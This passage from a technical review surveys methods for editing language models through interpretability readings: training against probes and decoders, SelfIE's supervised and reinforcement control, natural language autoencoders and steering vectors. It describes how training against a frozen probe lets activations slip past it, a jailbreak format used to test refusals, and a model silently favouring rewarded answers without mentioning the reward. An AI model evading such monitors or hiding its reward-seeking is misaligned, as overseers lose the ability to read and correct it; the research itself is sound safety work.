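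Pan and colleagues' control loss has no such term. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen used one in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), with β between 4 and 16, and computed it on 16 harmless exchanges at every step.

Because the penalty depends on the model's output, its gradient also trains the layers above the decoder's reading point, which would otherwise stay unchanged. These layers learn to restore the original output on unrelated text even when the activations below them have changed. If they did the same on dinner requests, the assistant would go back to steak while the decoder, which reads layer 15, still predicted a vegan dish. Freezing the upper layers prevents this, but then only the lower layers can adjust to satisfy both terms.

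### Edited weights compared with edited activations

*Steer2Edit* (2026) points out that activation steering of any kind works only while the model generates text and doesn't change the model's parameters. A weight change applies to every token of every prompt and reply. It needs no access to the model's internals at run time, so anyone can load the edited model into ordinary software and get the new behaviour.

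Weight training uses its compute up front. If one pass through one layer, forward or backward, counts as one unit, a round of activation optimization takes 64 units when the decoder is a copy of Llama-3-8B, since it runs forward and backward through the whole decoder. A round of weight training also runs through 15 layers of the target in each direction, which brings the total to 94. These counts ignore differences in prompt length, the small extra compute for updating an adapter, and any drift penalty. If training takes 100 steps on 16 stimuli each, it uses about 150,000 units, while optimizing one prompt's activations for 20 rounds uses 1,280. Weight training therefore uses less compute overall after roughly 118 prompts. A reusable steering vector also has to be computed only once, so compute alone is a poor reason to prefer weight training to a vector.

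Undoing an activation edit is trivial because one can just stop inserting the edited activation. Removing an adapter is nearly as easy, and one can also scale it down to weaken the behaviour. Once the adapter has been merged into the weights, the clean way to undo the change is to restore a saved copy of the original model.

The clearest advantage of activation edits over weight changes is that they affect only the prompts to which the engineer applies them. A weight change can affect any prompt, so the engineer has to test for side effects, and can test only the prompts that come to mind.

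### Interpretability readings as a training signal

Since 2025, researchers have been actively studying how to train a model on what its activations appear to contain, mostly using probes instead of decoders. A probe plays the same role in the training loop as a decoder, so the results are directly relevant to LatentQA's procedure.

The Zurich and Tübingen team started with two chat models that complied with harmful requests: Llama 3 8B Instruct, edited to remove its ability to refuse, and a Mistral model without a moderation mechanism. At each step, the model replied to harmful and harmless prompts, a probe scored the layer 19 activations on every reply token, and the gradient of the score was used to update LoRA adapters. As in LatentQA, the probe was frozen at first.

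The frozen probe failed. Its loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests, scoring above 0.40 on a measure of harmful compliance that runs from 0 to 1. Training had shifted the activations for harmful and harmless replies alike to the safe side of the probe's boundary. The two groups were as easy to tell apart as before, but the old boundary no longer separated them.

So the team refitted the probe after every update of the model, using 1,500 labelled replies. A refitted probe puts its boundary between the two groups wherever they are, so moving both together gains nothing. With this change, harmful compliance fell substantially and the models kept at least 95% of their score on general benchmarks. The same approach raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. These honesty gains are probably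 slightly inflated, because the team picked the best checkpoint by its honesty on the same 100 test prompts. Newly trained probes could still detect both properties afterwards.

The models almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb dish" is a delicious one. Many other replies were broken text, especially from Mistral. The loss specified only what the activations should not look like. A decoder at least makes it possible to specify a positive target, such as "The assistant will politely decline". In the honesty runs, however, the model challenged false premises in coherent prose.

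The change was also hard to remove. Applying the refusal-removing edit to the trained models changed their harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07. The same edit raised the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

LatentQA keeps its decoder frozen while the target model changes, the same arrangement that failed with the probe. The decoder may be harder to satisfy than a single linear boundary, because one activation has to produce the right answers to many different questions. But a shared shift in the activations could still produce those answers, and refitting the decoder takes much more compute than refitting the probe. It requires recording new activations from the changed target on thousands of training items and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Refitting the decoder occasionally, instead of after every step, would be a sensible compromise to test.

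An earlier experiment also found little benefit from a frozen probe's gradient. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fine-tuned the small model Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the probe and to 35% with it, a difference of three replies on 100 test prompts in a single training run. They had more success when they used the probe only to rank replies. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and they trained it to prefer the reply the probe rated least toxic over the one it rated most toxic. This cut toxic replies from 23% to 14%, though a classifier that read only the text did slightly better, at 11%. The gradient and ranking results aren't strictly comparable, because the gradient version also trained the model to imitate toxic comments.

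Ranking replies is a simple case of using a reading as a reward. The general form is reinforcement learning, which looks for a model π that earns a high reward r without straying too far from the original π₀. For the usual objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the known solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

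Suppose the original assistant suggests a vegan dish 10% of the time, and a vegan suggestion earns a reward of 1 and anything else 0. The best policy then suggests one 15% of the time with β = 2, 45% of the time with β = 0.5, and nearly always with β = 0.1. Bhalla and colleagues use readings to correct a reward that favours something unwanted. They subtract a multiple of the reading, so the new reward is r′ = r − λs, where s is the reading. In their tests, they planted habits such as overconfidence in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B. The model picked up much less of these habits with the corrected reward, though the size of the reduction varied by habit.

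*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) built the whole reward around probes to make Gemma-3-12B-IT invent fewer facts. One set of probes flags doubtful claims in the model's text. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and further probes score the retraction or correction. As the main safeguard, these scoring probes read activations during training from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. The trained model can therefore improve its score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. A language model also checks that the text is readable and on topic, so that the trained model can't earn a high reward for gibberish or irrelevant text that the probes happen to score highly.

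The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that reduction came from the corrections, which the system inserts as the model writes. The trained model on its own, without probes or corrections, accounted for 10 percentage points, which is the figure to compare with a weight change made through a decoder. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per reply against 63.6), so it did not improve simply by claiming less. Most benchmark scores barely moved, although MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, the behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe, but they say more optimization could reverse this.

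Their safeguard would not work in LatentQA's loop without modification. A frozen copy of the target computes the same activations on the user's request throughout training, so the decoder's answer would never change. The decoder would have to read the frozen copy's activations on the trained model's reply instead. But a gradient can't pass through the words of that reply, so the engineer would have to use the decoder's answer as a reward.

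## Editing concepts found by self-interpretation

An engineer can also use the decoder's descriptions instead of its gradient, and the target model can generate those descriptions itself. Chen and colleagues did this in March 2024 with SelfIE, in which LLaMA-2-70B-Chat summarizes one of its own activations as if it were a message, without being trained to do so. The descriptions help the engineer choose which of the model's 80 layers to change, and training then adjusts only that layer. Each update took 10 to 30 seconds, which is quick for a model with 70 billion parameters.

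### Locating the concept

For the dinner request, the search would go like this:

1. Run the request through the target model and save the activation of every token at every layer.
2. Insert one of these activations into the summary prompt. The prompt already contains the start of the reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:", so the model goes straight into a description.
3. Let the model finish the sentence.
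4. Score each word of the description by how much the activation raised its probability.
5. Repeat for other tokens and layers, and mark the places where steak comes up.

Chen and colleagues call the number in step 4 the *relevancy score*. If I is the summary prompt, h the activation and tᵢ the i-th word of the description, then

score(tᵢ) = p(tᵢ | I, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, h) − p(tᵢ | I, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the description is "steak with red wine" (the numbers here are invented). The model gives "steak" a probability of 0.40 with the activation in place and 0.001 without it, so "steak" scores 0.399. For "wine" the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.83, so it scores only 0.02. The words "steak with red" make "wine" likely whatever the activation contains, so the appearance of "wine" is poor evidence that the activation represents it. The score can also be too strict, because an activation that did represent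 wine might get the same low score.

The readings were most accurate when the activation was inserted below layer 20. Inserting it later probably leaves too few layers for the information to reach the output. Smaller versions of the model did worse, largely because they failed to follow instructions. When the prompt offered two possible answers, the 7B model gave neither in 27% of its replies, compared with 4% for the 70B model.

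The main example is the request "How to build a molotov cocktail?", which LLaMA refuses. Chen and colleagues described LLaMA's activations across tokens and layers and found mentions of gasoline, rags and glass bottles in many of the descriptions. They conclude that safety training only hides harmful answers on the surface.

Alternatively, the activation may encode only "Molotov cocktail". The same model processes the summary prompt, and it could add those ingredients to the description from information learned in training. The relevancy score would not reveal this, because "gasoline" is improbable without the activation in either case.

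Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that when a decoder had learned something that the target model hadn't, it often answered from its own knowledge. They also used six sets of factual questions from earlier papers, such as which currency a country uses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 64% right on average when it was given only the original text and the question, without activations. A LatentQA decoder with access to the activations also got 64%, and the untrained method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) got 38%. In SelfIE, the decoder and the target are the same model, so a description can't contain facts that the target never learned, but it can still contain facts that the target wasn't using at that point.

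Editing a place that encodes only "Molotov cocktail" could still change the answer, but it would affect the whole topic, not just the recipe. More generally, research on fact editing shows that knowing more about how a model recalls a fact does not always reveal the best way to change it.

### Sensitivity to the length of the vector

The descriptions a model gives without training also depend heavily on the length of the inserted vector. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vector that represents code for handling events, such as a mouse click. Without training, the model described it as a small hill. When the vector was twice as long, the model described it as an alarm, and at three times the length, as a formal gathering. All three descriptions were fluent, so an engineer who tried only one length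 would have had no warning that the description was wrong.

Pepper's team also tested topics from Wikipedia on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Untrained SelfIE identified the right topic 1.3% of the time, even with six attempts at different lengths. The team then kept the model frozen and trained a small adapter that multiplies the input vector by one number and adds a fixed vector to it. With only 4,097 trained numbers, this adapter raised the figure to 79.4%. An adapter with a full matrix reached 93.7%. A low-rank Activation Oracle trained on the same data did about as well as the full-matrix adapter when each had a single attempt.

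The topic test is somewhat unfair to SelfIE because it inserted differences between activations at layer 0, whereas Chen and colleagues inserted ordinary activations at layer 3 of a much larger model. The gap narrowed when Pepper and colleagues used ordinary activations. They asked questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the birthplace of *The Republic*'s author, and looked for the missing name (here Plato) in descriptions from every layer and token. The name appeared at least once for 56.4% of the questions with the untrained method and 91.0% with the trained adapter.

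On the questions where both methods succeeded, the name appeared in 4.26% of descriptions with the adapter but only 0.38% without it. This rate matters when choosing a layer to edit, because a search that generates one description per activation could easily miss a concept that is there, and the layer where the concept does appear may be partly due to chance. Another follow-up, *Superscopes* (2025), reports that earlier self-interpretation methods rarely succeed on MLP outputs, and addresses this by amplifying features before inserting them.

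### Supervised Control

Suppose the search finds steak at layer 6 of the dinner request. The engineer now needs a replacement activation v whose description fits the wanted reply. One way to get it is to run a sentence such as "The assistant recommends a lentil curry" through the model, describe the resulting activations, and keep one that mentions lentils. Training then changes the weights θ of layer ℓ (here layer 6) to reduce

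L(θ) = ‖v − f_θ(h^{ℓ−1})ᵢ‖²

Here h^{ℓ−1} denotes the activations entering the layer, f_θ the function the layer applies to them, and i the index of the token where "steak" appeared.

On its own, this loss would let the layer change its output on all other text too. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty computed on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. According to their main text, the penalty is the squared difference between the outputs of the edited and original layers. The formula in their appendix instead compares the edited layer's output with its input, and gives the penalty a weight of 100. Taken literally, that would train the layer to return its input unchanged on ordinary text. The main text's version makes more sense, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to find out which one Chen and colleagues used.

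The replacement can come from a different layer. In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained layer 3 to output an activation from layer 70 for which LLaMA had generated the description "The user is asking for a drink." They assume that all layers share roughly the same representation, because each adds its output to the same running total. But layer 4 then receives a vector that normally appears near the top of the model, where vectors tend to be much longer than near the bottom, so the activation is off-distribution for the layers that use it.

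Judging by the selected replies, the edit worked anyway. After eight updates, LLaMA defined a Molotov cocktail as a mixed drink of vodka, triple sec and citrus juice. It mentioned sugar when asked why one might be harmful, and suggested alcohol poisoning when told that Alice was in hospital because of one. The edit evidently did more than make LLaMA memorize a definition, though three replies are too few to establish how reliably it works.

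### Fact edits compared with ROME

The only comparison with other editing methods uses CounterFact, a benchmark of simple facts with false replacements. Chen and colleagues took 844 facts that LLaMA answered correctly and picked a random new answer for each. They searched for activations that LLaMA decoded as the old answer, and edited the first two layers where these appeared, with ten updates per fact. They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, RepE (which finds a direction for a concept from many examples) and ROME (which rewrites a fact through a small change to one MLP matrix).

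| Method | New answer on the edited prompt | New answer on a paraphrase | Correct answer on an unrelated prompt | Harmonic mean as printed | Harmonic mean recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.12% | 12.40% | 54.39% | 26.98% | 27.0% |
| RepE | 10.10% | 3.01% | 98.01% | 6.80% | 6.8% |
| ROME | 50.95% | 33.29% | 94.94% | 56.92% | 49.8% |
| Supervised Control | 58.40% | 36.12% | 90.43% | 59.77% | 53.7% |

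The harmonic mean is an average that stays low if any one score is low. The preprint's harmonic means for the first two methods are consistent with its other columns, but those for ROME and Supervised Control are too high. Recalculating them leaves the ranking unchanged and slightly widens the gap.

Supervised Control's lead in the paraphrase column, which Chen and colleagues emphasize as a sign of better generalization, is about 24 prompts out of 844 and could plausibly be chance. Its lead on the edited prompts, about 63, is less likely to be chance. It also damaged more of the unrelated answers than ROME did, so the table partly shows a stronger edit with larger side effects.

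The hardware also put ROME at a disadvantage. ROME needs a gradient through the layers above the edit to find its editing target, and on a model this large Chen and colleagues could compute that only for the last five layers. They used layer 75, the best of the five. ROME's inventors had found that middle layers play a large part in recalling facts, and designed the method to edit those layers. Chen and colleagues could fine-tune only the final layer. The table therefore supports using Supervised Control on a 70B model with the same hardware, but it doesn't show that editing by description beats ROME in general.

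(These scores are also not comparable with most others on CounterFact. The benchmark normally counts an edit as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, whereas here the model had to respond with it.)

### Overriding an instruction in the prompt

The strongest result for Supervised Control comes from 101 scenarios, written by Chen and colleagues, in which humans and aliens compete for something, such as the headline slot at a music festival. Each user prompt included an instruction telling LLaMA that its role required it to consider humans more important than aliens. Chen and colleagues used one scenario for the edit and the other 100 for testing.

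In the training scenario, LLaMA had described its layer 6 activation at the word "than" as a comparison of importance. The replacement activation came from layer 50, at the word "equal" in a sentence saying that aliens are as important as humans. Two updates, which took 20 seconds in total, were enough to make the edit.

| | Puts humans first | Treats both as equal | Other reply |
|---|---|---|---|
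| Before the edit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After the edit | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| After an edit with randomly chosen activations | 95% | 1% | 4% |

The last row shows that not every disturbance of the layer would have made LLaMA ignore the instruction, but it doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed. An engineer could have guessed, without a description from the model, that the word "equal" in a sentence about equality would make a good target. A comparison with targets chosen that way would have been more informative than one with random targets.

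The 100 test scenarios are also more alike than they may seem. The setting changes, but in the published examples the sentence containing "than", the word where the edit was made, is almost the same each time. A change to a layer's weights carries over to a new prompt to the extent that the layer's activations resemble those at the edit, and for that word they must be very similar. A better test would reword the instruction, for instance to "aliens matter less than people", or express the same preference without a comparison. It would also check whether LLaMA still follows instructions that legitimately rank one thing above another, such as "treat safety as more important than speed".

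### Reinforcement Control and its gradient

Reinforcement Control does not need a replacement activation. An evaluator reads the description and assigns a reward R, which in the main experiment was −1 if the description contained harmful objects and +1 otherwise. LLaMA itself was the evaluator. If h is the activation that the layer outputs, the loss is

L = −R · (hᵀ sg(h)) / ‖sg(h)‖²

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", an instruction to treat the value inside the brackets as a constant during differentiation. Numerically, sg(h) equals h, so the fraction is always 1 and the loss, which is used only for its gradient, is always −R.

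Chen and colleagues justify this loss by intuition: it should discourage the layer from producing h when the reward is negative. They don't work out the gradient, and the following derivation is not theirs. With sg(h) held constant,

∇L = −R · h / ‖h‖²

and a step of size η replaces h with

h − η∇L = (1 + ηR/‖h‖²) h

The new activation is a multiple of the old one. For a small step, a positive reward lengthens it and a negative reward shortens it without changing its direction. For example, suppose h = (3, 4), where the first number represents "the user is asking how to do something" and the second represents gasoline. With R = −1 and η = 1, the activation becomes (2.88, 3.84). Both numbers shrink by 4%, although the evaluator gave the negative reward only because of gasoline.

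Shrinking the activation has little effect on the layers above. LLaMA models rescale each activation to a standard length before attention or an MLP uses it, so the next attention step receives nearly the same input from this token. Shrinking does have some effect further up, because the outputs of later layers make up a larger share of the smaller running total, but this weakens everything the activation contains.

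The reward can nevertheless single out a concept, because training changes weights that all the tokens share. Let W again be the last matrix in the layer's MLP, and let mⱼ be the activity that W receives at token j. If every token j has its own reward Rⱼ, one gradient step gives

ΔW = η Σⱼ Rⱼ hⱼ mⱼᵀ / ‖hⱼ‖²

and on a token where the activity is m′, the output of W changes by

ΔW m′ = η Σⱼ Rⱼ (mⱼ · m′) hⱼ / ‖hⱼ‖²

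So the update adds the activations of rewarded tokens and subtracts those of penalized tokens, with more weight on tokens whose activity resembles m′.

Suppose there are two tokens, a rewarded one with activation (2, 0) and a penalized one with (2, 1), where the second number is again gasoline. Dividing each by its squared length gives (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.2). If mⱼ · m′ is 1 for both and η = 1, the output changes by

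(0.5, 0) − (0.4, 0.2) = (0.1, −0.2)

This change mostly reduces gasoline. The penalized token alone would have given a change of (−0.4, −0.2), which mostly reduces what the two tokens have in common. So when the tokens have similar activity, the shared weights turn the loss into something close to a difference-of-means direction, with the evaluator's rewards replacing labelled examples.

This requires both rewarded and penalized tokens. If the evaluator had penalized every description, there would have been no contrast between tokens, and the edit would have caused only shrinkage. The optimizer may also have an effect. Chen and colleagues used Adam for their other edits, and because Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, its steps don't follow the gradient exactly. Such a step can turn even a single activation, but the turn has no particular connection to the unwanted concept.

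### What Reinforcement Control achieved

Chen and colleagues trained layer 15 on one prompt, "How to build a molotov cocktail?", for eight updates of 30 seconds each. They then tested LLaMA on 388 harmful requests, on subjects such as credit card fraud and sabotaging a competitor. The model already refused nearly all of these when asked directly, so they wrapped each request in an attack that imitated an earlier conversation, added a row of exclamation marks, and supplied the first words of a compliant answer. Before training, SelfIE's descriptions had linked the exclamation marks to urgency and to a user in crisis.

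| | Harmful replies to direct requests | Harmful replies to attacked requests | Known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.84% | 89.06% | 100% |
| After | 1.79% | 4.4% | 95.85% |

An edit made from one prompt that contained no attack reduced harmful replies to attacked requests from about 346 to about 17. After the edit, LLaMA no longer correctly answered 35 of the same 844 facts. Its accuracy before the edit was 100% because the set included only facts it had answered correctly.

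The experiment didn't test whether the edited model refuses harmless requests for instructions, such as how to put out a gasoline fire or mix a vodka cocktail. The fact questions show only that it still answers simple factual prompts. The model may also have learned to refuse any request written in the attack format, which could be tested by asking for a soup recipe in that format.

The test also used only one attack. A refusal such as "I cannot provide instructions on how to commit credit card fraud" shows that the model still recognizes the request, so the replies don't support the claim of "erasing harmful knowledge". Testing whether the instructions come back would require other attacks or a little fine-tuning.

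As further evidence of erasure, Chen and colleagues report that most of the harmful descriptions were gone when they repeated the search after training. This is weaker evidence than the replies. Untrained descriptions change with the length of the vector, so just shrinking an activation might turn "gasoline, rag" into something that sounds harmless. In self-interpretation, the target's edited layer is also part of the decoder, so a missing description could mean either that the activation has changed or that the model now describes the same activation differently. Using a saved copy of the original model to describe the edited model's activations would distinguish between the two.

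Given the gradient, the most useful missing experiment is probably a run with shuffled rewards. If eight updates with randomly assigned rewards also made LLaMA refuse attacked requests, the descriptions would have contributed nothing. A comparison with a few minutes of ordinary fine-tuning on refusals would also help.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated either control experiment, on LLaMA-2 or on a newer model. Pepper and colleagues improved the reading step but did not use it for editing. Their adapter would be an obvious replacement for the untrained search, because it does not change the model's weights and makes the descriptions less sensitive to length.

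More recent work on self-editing models uses measured directions instead of descriptions. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model answers 500 problems four times each, then writes a program to change the model's weights. The prompt suggests computing a difference-of-means direction d from one layer's activations, wrong answers minus right ones, and scaling it to length 1. The program can replace an output matrix W of that layer with W − α d dᵀW. With α = 1, this removes everything W writes along d. In the example above, with (2, 1) for the wrong answer and (2, 0) for the right one, d is (0, 1), so the edit removes gasoline from the output of W and leaves the rest unchanged. This edit is much more selective than the gradient of Reinforcement Control on a single activation, but it requires knowing which answers were wrong.

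*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a similar edit by a 27-billion-parameter model. The model found a clear difference pattern in its activations at layer 56 and proposed removing an "excessive generation" direction from the output matrices. It named the direction, but it found the direction by measuring its activations. A 4-billion-parameter model in the same study instead proposed small random changes to its attention weights and found that they did harm.

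## Editing a written explanation and turning it back into an activation

To edit a layer with SelfIE, Chen and colleagues first had to find an activation whose description matched what they wanted. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) makes this search unnecessary, because its reconstructor can compute an activation from any text an engineer writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs in May 2026 to inspect Anthropic's Claude models. They edited explanations only to check that these were causally connected to the model's behaviour, not to outperform other steering methods. Vitenko later turned the same edit into a steering method and compared it with several others.

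### How the two halves learn

An NLA uses three copies of a language model. The target stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer is a full copy that receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes an explanation of four or five short paragraphs. The reconstructor stops at the layer the activations come from, usually about two thirds of the way up. It reads the explanation and computes a vector at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this vector is the state of a model that has just read a description, not the activation described. A trained matrix and a fixed offset convert the vector into an activation.

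If e is the explanation that the verbalizer writes for an activation h, and R(e) is the reconstruction, training tries to reduce the average of

L = ‖h − R(e)‖²

When both vectors have length 1, L equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the negative of this number as the reward. A perfect reconstruction then earns 0, a vector at a right angle −2, and one in the opposite direction −4. The usual score for a whole NLA is the *fraction of variance explained*:

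FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(e)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. An NLA that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20–40% of the variation between activations was lost on the way through English.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, since it turns a finished text into a vector. The verbalizer has to write its text word by word, which blocks the gradient, so it learns by reinforcement learning. For each activation, it writes several explanations, the reconstructor turns each one into a vector, and training makes those with better-than-average reconstructions more probable. If three explanations score −0.2, −0.3 and −0.7, the average is −0.4, so the first two become more likely and the third less likely.

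Training was unstable when both halves started as plain copies of the target. The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. To fix this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize snippets of text, then fine-tuned both halves on pairs of summaries and activations. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning then raised it from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Chalnev independently developed a very similar pair of models. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Chalnev's verbalizer starts with LatentQA-style questions and the prediction of nearby words instead of summaries. Engineers who work with a common open model may be able to skip the training, because trained NLAs for several such models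 came out with Anthropic's plain-language announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable, so the two halves could develop a private code. Replacing an English word would then have no predictable effect on the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by shuffling the explanations' paragraphs, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also found compositional structure in word-analogy tests, which gives some reason to expect that subtracting one reconstruction from another will isolate what differs between the two texts.

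### From an edited text to a steering vector

For the dinner request, the edit goes like this:

1. Run the request through the target model and record the activation h of one token at the layer that the NLA reads.
2. Let the verbalizer write an explanation e. Suppose it mentions a request for a dinner idea and a reply that will probably suggest steak.
3. Write an edited version e′ in which the reply will suggest a lentil curry. Also change anything that depends on the steak, such as a remark about grilling.
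4. Run both texts through the reconstructor and subtract: Δ = R(e′) − R(e).
5. Scale the difference to the length of the activation and add it at that token while the model generates its reply:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

It may seem simpler to replace h with R(e′), suitably scaled. The trouble is that R(e′) lacks everything the explanation left out. Take an activation with only three numbers, h = (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. The first number represents steak (positive) or lentils (negative), the second a dinner request, and the third something that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the user's hurry. The reconstructor might return (2, 2, 0) for the original text and (−1, 2, 0) for the edited one. Scaled to length 3, the replacement would be (−1.34, 2.68, 0), and the hurry would be gone. The difference is (−3, 0, 0), and with α = 1 the edited activation is

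(2, 2, 1) + 3 × (−1, 0, 0) = (−1, 2, 1)

The steak has become lentils and the rest is unchanged. Errors that the reconstructor makes on both texts cancel in the same way.

The scaling in step 5 discards the original length of Δ. If the engineer only swapped a comma for a semicolon, the two reconstructions might differ by (0, 0.1, 0). Scaling turns this into (0, 3, 0), which is as large a push as the lentil edit gave. It is worth recording the length of Δ before scaling and comparing it with the length that a harmless rewording produces.

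One could also use the verbalizer as Pan and colleagues use their decoder, updating h by gradient descent to make a desired explanation more likely. But an explanation is several paragraphs long, so most of the loss would come from its phrasing.

### The couplet

In the experiment with the rhyme on "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit in each of its five paragraphs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every mention. The explanation also contained invented details, including a line about a white jacket. These details were the same in the original and edited explanations, so their effect should largely have cancelled.

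The word "rabbit" no longer appeared in the rhyme once α reached 0.5, but even then fewer than 80% of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house". One completion was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit worked only about half the time. The team suggests that the plan for the rhyme may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may reproduce it imperfectly.

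Replacing the activation outright, instead of adding a difference, did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same method consistently produced "mouse" on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 when the team used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning. This suggests the choice of layer was at least part of the problem on Opus.

Because the edited text contained "mouse" many times, the vector may have produced this result simply by making the word "mouse" more likely, without changing anything that could be called a plan.

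### Changing which answers the model expects to be rewarded

The team's second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt gives Opus 4.6 a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user then asks for a random odd number. The model always gives an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward. The reward information was especially strong at the bracket that closes the formula's tag. The team edited the explanation at that token so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and computed the difference vector. They averaged this vector over five explanations of the same activation, since the verbalizer writes a different text each time. They then added the average at that token only, and repeated the procedure ten times.

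The edit raised the share of odd numbers more than a random vector did, and every reply was still a number. The edit replaced only the word for a reward, so it can't have worked by making a particular number more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures what the model believes about the reward.

However, the edit may have only weakened the reward information, rather than turned the reward into a penalty. Opus gives odd numbers whenever the formula is absent, so both changes would have the same effect. The random vector doesn't rule this out, because it has no particular connection to the reward. One could distinguish the two by asking the model for any number, odd or even. It should mostly choose odd numbers if the edit created a penalty for even ones, and return to its usual mix if the edit only weakened the reward information.

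The behaviour is also fragile. The share of even replies varies with small details of the prompt and with the size of the reward, and the experiment does not seem to work through Anthropic's public API.

### HyperSteer, a direct map from text to vectors

A reconstructor learns to reproduce activations that occur while a model reads text. An engineer who only wants to steer could instead train a text-to-vector map directly for steering. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) did this in *HyperSteer*, about a year before NLAs appeared. Their map is a shortened copy of the target model that takes an instruction, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and returns a steering vector. They added the vector to the target's activations at layer 20 and trained the map to raise the probability of replies that follow the instruction. The training set contained about 16,000 instructions.

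One version of HyperSteer takes only the instruction as input, while another also takes the target model's activations on the user's prompt. A judge model gave each steered reply three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it answered the prompt, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The table gives the harmonic mean of these scores.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, instructions from training | Gemma-2-2B, new instructions | Gemma-2-9B, instructions from training | Gemma-2-9B, new instructions |
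|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer with activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, text only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |

(Prompting involves no training, so for that method the two columns are just two sets of instructions.)

The text-only version did better on unseen instructions than difference-of-means directions did on instructions for which they had examples. Access to the activations helped a great deal, which suggests that the best vector for an instruction depends on the prompt. This also supports using NLA edits, because the verbalizer's explanation starts from the activation on the current prompt.

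A later independent test was less favourable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each method strengthened a wanted concept in Gemma-2-2B's replies, again on a scale from 0 to 2, and its side effects. HyperSteer raised the concept score by 0.79, compared with 0.96 for prompting. It also lowered the relevance of the replies by 0.34 and their fluency by 0.16, compared with 0.11 and 0.01 for prompting. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, HyperSteer's effect on the concept stayed the same, but the loss of relevance doubled to 0.72.

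Neither team tested an NLA reconstructor, so nobody knows how it would score on these instructions.

### VERS: one direction from 35 edits

Vitenko's single-author preprint contains by far the most thorough test of explanation edits. Its method, VERS (Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer), is meant to shorten the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models often find an answer and then check it repeatedly. Vitenko trained an NLA for layer 20 of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B and used it to build a direction that discourages these checks.

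All 35 edits come from one correct solution to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Vitenko drew 42 correct solutions at random and picked the one with the most paragraph breaks right before a word like "Wait" or "But". At each of these breaks, the verbalizer explains the activation, and the last paragraph of its explanation predicts the text to come. Vitenko replaces that paragraph with a fixed one that predicts a continuation such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows."

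The fixed paragraph imitates the verbalizer's style. The explanations contain "Wait" in 43.6% of cases before a paragraph that starts with "Wait", compared with 1.7% before an ordinary paragraph. The edit therefore replaces one kind of verbalizer prediction with another.

For each break i, the difference is δᵢ = R(e′ᵢ) − R(eᵢ). Vitenko scales each difference to length 1, so that all the breaks count equally, averages them, and scales the average to length 1 again. If N is the result, steering changes the activation at a paragraph break to

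h′ = h + α‖h‖N

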